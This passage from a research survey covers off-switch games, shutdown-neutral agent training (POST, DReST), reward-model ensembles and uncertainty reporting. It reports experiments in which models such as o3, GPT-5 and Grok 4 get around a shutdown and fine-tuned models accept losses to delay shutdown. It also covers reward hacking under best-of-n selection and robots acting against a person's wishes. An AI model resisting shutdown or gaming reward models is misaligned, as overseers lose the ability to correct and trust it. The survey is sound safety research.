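In the original game, the robot's beliefs about the person are given. In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's December 2025 version, the robot learns about her from a message she sends first, which is a set of comparisons between options. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, then chooses between its own proposal, the status quo and deferring to her. If it defers, she compares the proposal and the status quo, with some random noise in her judgement of each. The robot's payoff is her true utility,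 so she has no reason to send false preferences.

The results depend on whether she makes errors and whether the robot is uncertain:

| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Person makes errors | deferring is never optimal | depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

The last case is the realistic one. Suppose the robot's best estimate is that its proposal is one point better than the status quo, so acting is worth 1 relative to the status quo. Suppose also that the noise in the person's judgement of each option has a standard deviation of one point. If the robot is certain of its estimate, it expects her to choose correctly 76 percent of the time, so deferring is worth 0.76. If its uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of one point, deferring is worth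 0.91, which is still less than acting. With a standard deviation of three points, deferring is worth 1.65, so the robot defers.

Benavoli and colleagues also study a person who makes no random errors but cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are within a threshold of each other, as in an indifference region. They subtract a small penalty because the robot's payoff from deferring on such a pair is less precise. Again, a robot with no uncertainty has no reason to defer on those pairs.

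Each of 1,000 simulations of the random-error version drew a utility function at random and gave the robot 30 noisy preferences. As the theory predicts, a robot that used only a point estimate, its single most probable utility function, never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full range of uncertainty sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. These results suggest that even a rough measure of uncertainty is enough to restore some deference.

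A single reward model's score is also a point estimate, so a system that relies on it alone has no reason to ask a person for guidance. With an ensemble of reward models, a wide spread in the scores could be a reason to ask.

The 2025 version treats a robot that does not defer as having disabled its off-switch. This is a strong reading, because an assistant that books a train without asking has not prevented anyone from cancelling the ticket or turning the assistant off. The results show when consulting a person benefits the robot, which is only part of what makes a system safe to switch off.

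### When the person has several utilities

A rational person with conflicting utilities can look error-prone when she is forced to choose, so a robot that is certain about her would never defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore let her say that two options are incomparable, and they score each outcome separately under each utility. If the robot defers, she accepts its proposal only if it is better than the status quo under all her utilities. Their main result is that neither acting nor doing nothing then dominates deferring to a rational person.

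Showing that deferring is not dominated is much weaker than showing that the robot will choose it. Suppose a robot proposes the clinic, which scores (10, 0), and the status quo is postponement, which scores (3, 3). A resident who cannot rank them will keep the status quo if the robot asks. Deferring therefore gives (3, 3) and acting gives (10, 0). Neither dominates the other, so the theorem does not determine which the robot should choose.

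The earlier decision rules lead to different choices. Under maximin, the robot does not build the clinic, because the clinic's lowest score is 0 and the status quo's is 3. Under equal-weight averaging, it builds the clinic without asking, because the clinic averages 5 and the status quo averages 3. It does the same under minimax regret, because the clinic falls at most three points short of the status quo, while the status quo falls as many as seven points short of the clinic. Benavoli and colleagues describe the robot as undecided in such cases and say it takes no action, which in effect adds a cautious default to the theorem.

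They also note that their results hold specifically where one option is strictly better than the other. Outside those cases, uncertainty can even favor acting over asking. Suppose the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to gain the resident five points of health and lose her one of recreation, or to gain her five of recreation and lose her one of health. In either case, she could not rank the plan against the status quo, so she would turn it down. But the plan's average gain is two points on each scale. A robot that averages over its uncertainty will find that acting dominates deferring, and will carry out a plan that it knows she would reject.

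### Giving shutdown priority

Uncertainty and incomparability give the robot a reason to defer in some cases, but an off-switch has to work in every case. Benavoli and colleagues therefore add a shutdown instruction to the game. They want the robot never to block a shutdown the person has requested or cause one she hasn't, and they want her task preferences to stay independent of her shutdown preferences.

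Giving a robot a bonus for obeying causes problems whether the bonus is finite or infinite. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, since a fixed reward for staying on would lead the robot to block shutdown, and a fixed reward for shutting down would lead it to seek shutdown. It also has to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. A bonus of 100 is enough if the robot has one task worth 30, but not if it has four such tasks, worth 120 together, so no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. With an infinite bonus, an obedient robot could no longer tell a good plan from a mediocre one, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 4.

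They solve this with lexical priority. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only when the options tie. No amount of task reward can then outweigh a shutdown request, and the robot still picks the best plan among the obedient ones.

They recommend building this order into the robot. If it had to learn the order from comparisons that did not record whether the person wanted a shutdown, it would learn whichever preference was more common in the data. It might then block shutdowns or cause them.

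A reward set cannot represent lexical priority exactly, because lexical priority breaks the continuity axiom. Any difference in the chance of obeying, however small, outweighs the task, but when the difference reaches zero, the robot chooses based on the task. In practice, if every action carries a slightly different risk of disobedience, the robot will spend all its effort on reducing that risk. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem with a rule such as "do not kill", which could stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave how to build such a system to future work.

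### Leaving the time of shutdown unranked

Elliott Thornley wants to design agents whose own preferences are incomplete, whatever human values are like. In the work discussed so far, the person's values are incomplete and the robot has to represent them.

His starting point is a theorem about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the button has a 50 percent chance of being pressed, and the agent can cut this to 10 percent by interfering. If staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7 and interfering has an expected value of 9.4. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers staying on will reliably interfere, and one that prefers shutting down will press the button itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, which include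 transitive preferences, planning by backward induction, and indifference to the act of interfering itself.

An agent with no preference about shutdown would have no such motive. But Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent with complete preferences easily loses this neutrality. If it values a short run and a long run equally, any small improvement to the long run will make the agent prefer it. An agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after the improvement, just as adding the garden did not create a preference between the clinic and the park.

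Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory runs from the agent's start to its shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between any two of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

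This gap is wider than the one between the clinic and the park. A large enough improvement would make the clinic preferable to the park, but no improvement would make a POST agent prefer a trajectory of a different length. The gap also doesn't reflect what people want. A user may much prefer a good report tomorrow to a poor one today, but the agent still has no preference between finishing today and finishing tomorrow.

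Together with some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent will not accept lower scores to change the chances of different trajectory lengths. Suppose an agent has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. By spending time on a script that keeps it running, it could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75 percent, but its scores would fall to 1 and 7. Its expected score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent refuses anyway, because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late.

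If such an agent can make a plan and keep to it, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. Thornley also stresses that an agent can satisfy Neutrality without having good values. One that wanted only paperclips would try to make as many as possible in whatever time it had, without giving anything up to get more time. He intends POST as an additional safeguard in case training fails to give an agent the right goals or an aversion to resisting shutdown.

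### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced a reward for this purpose, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same environment many times without being able to remember its earlier choices. In round i, it receives

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score, m is the highest score possible for the trajectory length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, n is the number of times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

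Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer trajectories, so a score of 5 out of 5 gets the same reward as 9 out of 9. The other factor discourages repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the short trajectory in the first round has its second reward multiplied by 0.95 if it repeats the choice and by 1.05 if it switches. The agent cannot remember what it chose, so it cannot alternate, and its best policy is to pick each length half the time and do as well as possible within that length.

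*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from very simple agents to neural networks. Some of their agents collected coins in grid worlds, where stepping on a button delayed shutdown. Neutrality measured how evenly an agent chose between run lengths, on a scale from 0 to 1. Usefulness measured the share of available coins it collected for the length it chose. On new grids, two kinds of agent trained with DReST scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinarily trained agents scored 0. Both DReST agents scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinarily trained agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped prevent overfitting to the training grids.

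*Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice* fine-tunes four language models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, on written choices such as whether to shut down early after a mediocre analysis or late after a good one. In October 2026 it replaced an earlier version whose results partly depended on the order of the answer options. The models' neutrality was at most 0.06 with ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.65 and 0.88 with DReST. The DReST-trained models still almost always picked the better piece of work for a given length.

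A harder test used gambles that did not appear in training, like the one about the script. The table shows how often each model gave something up to delay its shutdown. In the second test, doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
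| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

A neutral model would score zero throughout. DReST moved every model towards zero, but on the main test they all still accepted a loss to delay shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The models do not seem to be just answering more randomly, since that would push the rates towards 50 percent, and two models fell below 50 percent on the small-gain test. The DReST models also still changed the shutdown time in at least 95 percent of answers when this improved their work without any loss. But these are small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and their answers may not predict what a capable agent would do during a real task.

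Neutrality also does not prevent some dangers. An agent might create other agents if this helped it at every trajectory length, and those agents might not be neutral. Cullen and colleagues' update includes the reply that a neutral agent would at least not give anything up to hide its attempts to create them, so people would be more likely to notice.

### Whether the remedy is worth its price

Thorstad doubts that the theorem gives much reason to expect catastrophic resistance to shutdown. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. He compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something nasty off the pavement but drops it when told to.

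Thorstad reads the experiments the same way. Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

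His argument relies on the same mechanism as the off-switch game, so it has the same weak point. In both, a request changes the agent's behaviour because the agent cares what people want and thinks it might be wrong. Thornley's proposal is for agents that lack one of those qualities after training. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely training is to produce such agents, which neither the theorem nor the experiments settle.

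Thorstad's second objection is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before an early shutdown, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect 100. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, so it collects 50.5 coins on average. It would do the same if delaying shutdown let it collect a million. The agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because that measure compares it only with the best policy for the trajectory length it chose.

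Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley replies that outside such puzzles an agent can rarely fix when it will be shut down, since nearly every option leaves some chance of each possible running time. The agent then ranks options by how well it would do for each running time, so it works hard without choosing at random. This reduces the loss of usefulness but does not remove it. For example, a delivery robot might refuse to spend time recharging if the only benefit was to keep running, so its owner would have to make recharging part of the task.

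### Principles that no single ranking can satisfy

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that some AI systems should have uncertain objectives even if they could learn everything about human values. His evidence comes from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy several principles at once that most people find compelling.

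One of these proofs, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations:

- **A:** a small population, all with a very high welfare of 100.
- **A+:** the same people at 101, plus a very large number of others at 1.
- **B:** as many people as in A+, all at 2.
- **Z:** as many people as in B, all at 3.

A+ is no worse than A, because everyone in A is better off and the added lives are worth living. B is at least as good as A+ if the added group is large enough, because everyone in B is equally well off and most people gain. Z is better than B, because everyone is better off. But many people also think A is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large, including Z. These four judgements form a cycle, so a complete and transitive ranking must violate at least one of them.

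Learning a reward function from people's judgements does not solve this problem, because the result is still a complete ranking and so must also violate one of the principles. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to choose which one to give up while there is so little agreement, especially in systems that allocate medical care or control weapons. He suggests leaving some pairs unranked instead, but proves that one unranked pair is not enough to break such a circle. If A and Z were the only unranked pair, the other three judgements would still imply that Z is better than A. The system therefore has to be uncertain about at least two of the principles.

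He also considers giving probabilities to complete rankings. This works only if the system does more than average them, because the average is again a single complete ranking.

Eckersley ends with two conjectures, still unproven, about how uncertainty in an AI system's objectives relates to severe unintended side effects. Other work suggests that the decision rule matters as much as the uncertainty. In inverse reward design, for instance, uncertainty about lava protected the robot only when it planned for the worst case.

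### The cost of caution

Eckersley lists several things a system could do when its objectives conflict, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option. He considers none of them ideal. The drawbacks of the first two grow as the reward set gets larger, because a larger set contains more disagreements.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices a day for the town, each between an option that is better for health and one that is better for recreation. Each choice has a tipping point, the weight on health above which the healthier option is the better choice, and the tipping points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system asks whenever the tipping point lies inside its range of weights. With a range from 0.45 to 0.55, it asks 100 questions a day. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, it asks 400, and with the full range from 0 to 1, it asks all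 1,000. If each answer takes a minute, 400 questions take nearly seven hours.

A hurried person is also likely to make more mistakes, which lowers the value of asking. In the first example, where the robot was 60 percent sure of its plan, deferring stops being worthwhile once she is wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Asking also interrupts her. A robot that is 90 percent sure gains only one point by consulting a perfect judge, so it should not ask if the interruption would set her back by more than one point.

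The system will ask fewer questions over time if it simply doesn't know the town's values yet. But if those values are incomplete, its questions may not become less frequent unless residents make the kind of commitment that Chang describes. Without that commitment, the system has to keep asking, stay with the default, or adopt a rule for acting without an answer.

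## Reporting uncertainty about values

When a system leaves a choice to the council, the council needs to know what is still open and why. A system with a reward set could describe the town's projects in at least five ways. The table's averages and variances weight r1 and r2 equally.

| Report | For the town | What the council cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| One score per option | clinic 5, park 5, small works 4, postponement 3 | that the clinic is worth nothing under r2 |
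| Score and variance | clinic and park 5 (variance 25), small works 4 (0), postponement 3 (0) | that the clinic does well exactly where the park does badly |
| Interval per option | clinic and park 0 to 10, small works 4, postponement 3 | the same |
| Undominated options | clinic, park, small works | how much depends on the choice between them |
| Worst-case regret | small works fall at most 6 points short of the best project | which project would be better, and under which reward |

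A regret bound, such as the uninformativeness that Lazzati and Metelli calculate, is most useful when it is close to zero, because the council can then act without settling its remaining disagreements. If the bound is large, the council learns only that acting without settling them could lead to high regret.

### Overlapping intervals

Reporting a separate interval for each option discards information about how the options compare under the same reward function. Interval dominance therefore cannot rule out the plain clinic (A) when the clinic with a garden (A+) is available. Their ranges, 0 to 10 and 1 to 11, overlap, although A+ is one point better under every reward function. A council that saw only the intervals might think the garden could make the clinic worse.

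*RewardUQ* counts a reward model as confident about a pair of responses only if their reward intervals do not overlap. It combines opposite ends of the two intervals to find the lowest and highest probability that a person prefers one response. For example, if response A's reward ranges from 0 to 10 across the set of reward functions, and A+ scores 1 higher than A under every function, the gap calculated this way ranges from 1 − 10 = −9 to 11 − 0 = 11. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a probability between about 0.01 percent and 99.998 percent that a person prefers A+. The actual gap of 1 gives about 73 percent.

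A system can avoid this by calculating the gap between two options under each reward function, then reporting the range of gaps. The gap for A+ over A is exactly 1 under every reward function, while the gap for the clinic over the park ranges from −10 to 10. Subtracting also cancels any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt. 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, but the system doesn't have to store a range for each pair. It can store each response's score from every ensemble member and calculate the gaps on request.

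### "I do not know" and "your values do not settle this"

None of the five reports shows whether a resident has an exact weighting that the system hasn't learned or has no exact weighting at all. In both cases, the set could contain every average of r1 and r2. Checking whether the intervals narrow as answers come in is not a reliable test, because dilation can widen an interval even when the resident has an exact weighting.

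To tell the two cases apart, the system has to represent the range of weights that makes up the resident's values separately from its own uncertainty about where that range begins and ends. For the resident who prefers the clinic to postponement but cannot compare the clinic with small works, the range begins somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4 and ends somewhere above 0.4.

| Pair | What follows from her answers | Truthful report |
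|---|---|---|
| Clinic and postponement | her whole range is above 0.3 | "You prefer the clinic." |
| Clinic and small works | her range extends to both sides of 0.4 | "Your values do not settle this." |
| Clinic and park | her range may or may not extend above 0.5 | "You either prefer the park or cannot compare the two, and I do not know which." |

The system could resolve the last case by asking her about the clinic and the park. Asking again about the clinic and small works would help only if she had changed her mind. A list of undominated options would not show this difference. The reports also depend on whether she meant "cannot compare" rather than "I haven't thought about it".

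An ordinary ensemble cannot separate uncertainty in the annotations from uncertainty due to limited data, because its members learn from labels that leave out the annotators' disagreement. Wang and Chau trained a classifier that keeps this disagreement and returns a set of predictions. A developer could train several such classifiers, then use the width of each set to measure uncertainty in the annotations and the variation between classifiers to measure the effect of limited data. But a wide set could still mean either that individual annotators were torn or that they disagreed with one another.

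### What ensemble disagreement measures

Most reward models that report uncertainty use the disagreement among an ensemble's members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this disagreement can reveal. They treat each member's score for a response as the response's true quality plus an error. In the simplest version, the error of member j is

e_j = c + u_j,

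where c is a shared error that every member makes and u_j is the member's own error. The errors average zero over the possible responses and are independent of one another.

If J members are averaged, the shared error remains in full, while their own errors partly cancel:

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. The true quality and the shared error are part of every score, so both disappear when the mean is subtracted. Only the members' own errors are left:

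expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. Then Var(c) = ρ and Var(u) = 1 − ρ. For five members, the results are:

| Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
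| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The variance and the disagreement always add up to 1, so the ensemble whose members agree more is less reliable. Adding members helps little when the correlation is high. With a correlation of 0.8, no number of members can bring the variance below 0.8.

This comparison keeps the size of each member's error fixed. If instead the variance of the shared error stays at 0.2 while that of the members' own errors doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, disagreement rises from 0.64 to 1.28 and the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.36 to 0.52. Greater disagreement is then a useful warning that the mean is less reliable. A developer therefore needs to know which part of the error is changing before treating high or low disagreement as a danger sign.

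### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose all five members of the ensemble score an answer in list form two points above the same answer in prose. People may value the list two points more, or they may value the two answers equally while every member overrates lists by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If h is any quantity that varies between responses and averages zero, adding h to every response's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The disagreement between members also stays the same, but the error of their mean changes. To identify the shared error, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

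Searching for high scores makes the undetected error more harmful. In best-of-n sampling, let K be the number of responses, and suppose the tails of the mean's error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive λ, exp(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over the K responses. Each term in the sum has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2), so

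expected largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

With the best choice of λ, the right-hand side is √(2v log K). The selected response's score therefore exceeds its true quality by at most this much on average, ignoring any constant shared by all responses to the prompt. The selected response can fall short of the best available one by up to twice as much, because the ensemble may also score the best one too low.

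For the five-member ensembles in the table, the limit on overrating with 32 responses is 1.58 at a correlation of 0.2 and 2.41 at a correlation of 0.8. With 1,024 responses, the limits rise to 2.23 and 3.41. Actual results can fall well below the limits. In simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of responses, the average shortfall in quality never exceeded 12 percent of its limit.

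### Measuring against outside evidence

One way to estimate the error that an ensemble's members share is to compare their mean with an anchor, an outside measure of quality such as a stronger reward model. If the anchor's own errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², they add τ² to the apparent variance of the mean's error and nothing to the disagreement among members, so the shared error looks larger than it is.

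Afrin and Shihab correct for this with two anchors. Let e be the mean's error and η₁ and η₂ the anchors' errors. Measured against the anchors, the ensemble's errors are e − η₁ and e − η₂. If e, η₁ and η₂ all average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, then

E[(e − η₁)(e − η₂)] = E[e²],

because every other term averages zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625 and each anchor's errors had a variance of 1, a single anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623.

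The method depends on the anchors making different mistakes from the ensemble and from each other. If both anchors overrate lists by as much as the ensemble does, subtracting their scores cancels this error, and the ensemble looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate reward model. An exact check is possible for arithmetic, but not for whether the town should build a clinic.

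Their tests on real models compared two outside reward models from different families, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where values matter more. The ensemble's estimated shortfall on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 using one anchor and 7.3 using the other.

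Another test combined three DeBERTa reward models with one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. A panel of four of these was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The most carefully controlled test covered all 31 possible panels of the five models. For each maths problem, a language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers, and the panel picked one. A perfect judge could have picked a correct answer for about 37 percent of the 120 test problems.

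| Rule for combining five reward models | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights based on how errors vary together | 10.8% |

None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. Using five reward models instead of one clearly reduced overrating of the chosen answers, but it raised the share of correct answers by an average of only 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

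Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that replaces the assumption about the tails with a fixed scale for the scores. With 80 pairs of answers for estimating the variance, the guarantee was no better than the limits of the scale. They calculated that a useful estimate would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Asking people where the ensemble disagrees

If disagreement among an ensemble's members identified the responses on which the ensemble was wrong, developers could save money by asking people about those responses first, an approach called active learning. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested active learning on people's comparisons of summaries. The ensemble members all started from the same pretrained language model, which had 417 million parameters. Each algorithm could choose 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons to learn from.

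Three methods of choosing pairs did not do significantly better than choosing at random: taking the pairs on which the members disagreed most, the pairs that one randomly chosen member scored highest, and the pairs on which a model's predicted probability was closest to 50 percent. Pairs near 50 percent may be poor choices because people are often divided about them, so one more answer adds little information.

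To test the uncertainty estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and compared how much each ensemble's members disagreed about a pair of summaries with the ensemble's error on that pair. The rank correlation was at most 0.36. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70 percent of the time. An ensemble's probabilities can therefore be accurate overall even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

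Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Later work found that ensembles from different pretraining runs disagree more, which fits this explanation. The explanation also fits Afrin and Shihab's analysis, since errors inherited from the shared model would not show up as disagreement. Gleave and Irving caution that their test may underestimate active learning because the algorithms could only choose from existing pairs, not create more informative ones. An earlier study trained reward models from scratch for simulated robots and Atari games, and found that active learning helped in about three quarters of tasks.

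Afrin and Shihab ran a small trial of a similar idea, using prompts with high disagreement for preference training. Over three training runs, a separate judge's score rose by an average of 0.023, with a 95 percent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This interval is too wide to show whether using these prompts helped.

### Calibrating reward models

*RewardUQ* tests intervals against people's choices, which provide outside evidence that an ensemble's own scores do not. It counts how often a model is confident and right, and how often it is confident and wrong. It also checks the bounds on the predicted probabilities. If the lower bounds for a group of comparisons average 60 percent but people make the predicted choice only 50 percent of the time, the penalty is 10 points. A model that gives bounds of 0 and 100 percent every time will always pass this check, so the check is useful only alongside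 the count of confident answers.

*RewardUQ* finds that the model's size and starting point matter most among the design choices it compares. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for scoring responses, while most earlier studies started from general pretrained models. As with ensembles, good results on ordinary comparisons may not carry over to the responses that optimisation selects.

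Hahami and colleagues argue that ordinary Bradley-Terry training harms calibration because it gives the same label to preferences held with 51 percent and 99 percent confidence. They recommend keeping the confidence levels and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The Bradley-Terry loss also rewards accurate probabilities, though, so most of the benefit may come from keeping the confidence levels rather than changing the loss.

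Calibration is easier when a computer can check the result. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A language model continues each partial solution eight times, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer shows how promising the step was. No similar test can show how much weight health should get relative to recreation.

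### Rewarding honest forecasts

Developers who train a system to report its uncertainty need to reward honest reports. For a single probability, they can use a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what it believes. The Brier score is one example. If a system believes that a resident will choose the clinic with probability p but reports f, its expected penalty is

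(f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when f = p.

A system with a credal set may instead represent the probability as a range from 50 to 70 percent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011). In 2012 they proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts.

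In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that if an honest report must have at least as high an expected score as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set, then the scoring rule must give every report the same score. For example, suppose Ann believes that the probability is exactly 60 percent, and Ben believes only that it is between 50 and 70 percent. When the true probability is 60 percent, Ben's honest report of "50 to 70" must have at least as high an expected score as "exactly 60", and Ann's honest report of "exactly 60" must have at least as high an expected score as "50 to 70". The two reports must therefore have equal expected scores, so Ann loses nothing by claiming to be less certain than she is.

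In *Scoring imprecise credences*, philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that two of James Joyce's views are incompatible. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that we should represent them with sets of distributions.

Singh and colleagues get around the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the council will draw a number λ at random between 0 and 1, then act as if the probability were

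(1 − λ) × lower forecast + λ × upper forecast.

The council tells the forecaster this in advance and pays it a share of the resulting benefit. If the council fixed λ at 1/2, Ben could report "exactly 60" and get the same result as with "50 to 70". When λ is random, only his true lower and upper limits give the council the right probability, by his own standards, for every λ, because "exactly 60" is right only when λ is 1/2.

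This works only if Ben uses the council's λ to evaluate his own prospects, which resolves his indecision for him. The incentive may also be weak. If the benefit depends on the Brier score, reporting "exactly 60" raises Ben's penalty by an average of only 0.0033, compared with an expected penalty of about 0.24 for an honest report. If the council chooses between only a few projects, many different forecasts will lead to the same decision, so Ben will have no reason to distinguish between them.

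In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule for single probabilities and ask which forecasts the forecaster would find acceptable. The answer depends on the forecaster's decision rule. Suppose the forecaster's set of probabilities contains only 0.3 and 0.7, perhaps because two experts disagree.

| Decision rule | Acceptable forecasts |
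|---|---|
| E-admissibility | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Dominance | everything from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Maximin, with the Brier score | 0.5 |

E-admissibility here applies to the set as it stands, without adding averages. Under maximin, the forecaster reports 0.5 if that lies between its lowest and highest probabilities, and otherwise reports whichever of the two is closer to 0.5. A system using this rule could therefore report 50 percent both for a fair coin and for a question it knows nothing about. The other two rules provide more information, but only if the system lists all its acceptable forecasts.

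All these methods need an outcome to score against. If a system forecasts whether a resident will choose the clinic, her choice can be used to score the forecast. But if the system reports that her values do not determine which option is better, a forced choice cannot confirm or refute the report. A better check would be to let her answer "cannot compare" and then apply the small-improvement test.

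### Reports in words

Language models can also report uncertainty in words, but their explanations of its source may be unreliable. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models had declined to answer by choosing an "Unknown" option. Without that option, the models answered about 66 percent of them correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When asked why they had declined, the models attributed it to the question being unanswerable, rather than to their own inability, in 94.6 to 100 percent of cases. If models do the same with questions about values, a model may report that a person's values do not settle a matter when it has failed to work out the answer.

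Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined and ChatGPT Astra declined 63 percent of the time. The Claude models declined 36 to 49 percent of the time, and the Gemini models about 6 percent. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one made every model decline more often, but the increases were modest and statistically clear for only two models. A user therefore cannot tell what a model's "no answer" means without knowing how often that model normally declines. Larger models may not solve the problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, found that size made almost no difference to how well the models of that time recognised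 such questions.

Some evidence suggests that people can use advice given as a set of possible answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes earlier work in which such advice made people's answers more accurate. Many systems that give this advice use conformal prediction, which builds sets that contain the correct answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that this guarantee may matter less to people than making good decisions or getting a set of a useful size.

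The guarantee also has no clear meaning when values conflict, because there may be no single correct answer for the set to contain. A list of the clinic, the park and small works would not help the council much, even if all three belong on it. The council would learn more from a report that the clinic is best if health has more than half the weight and the park is best if health has less.
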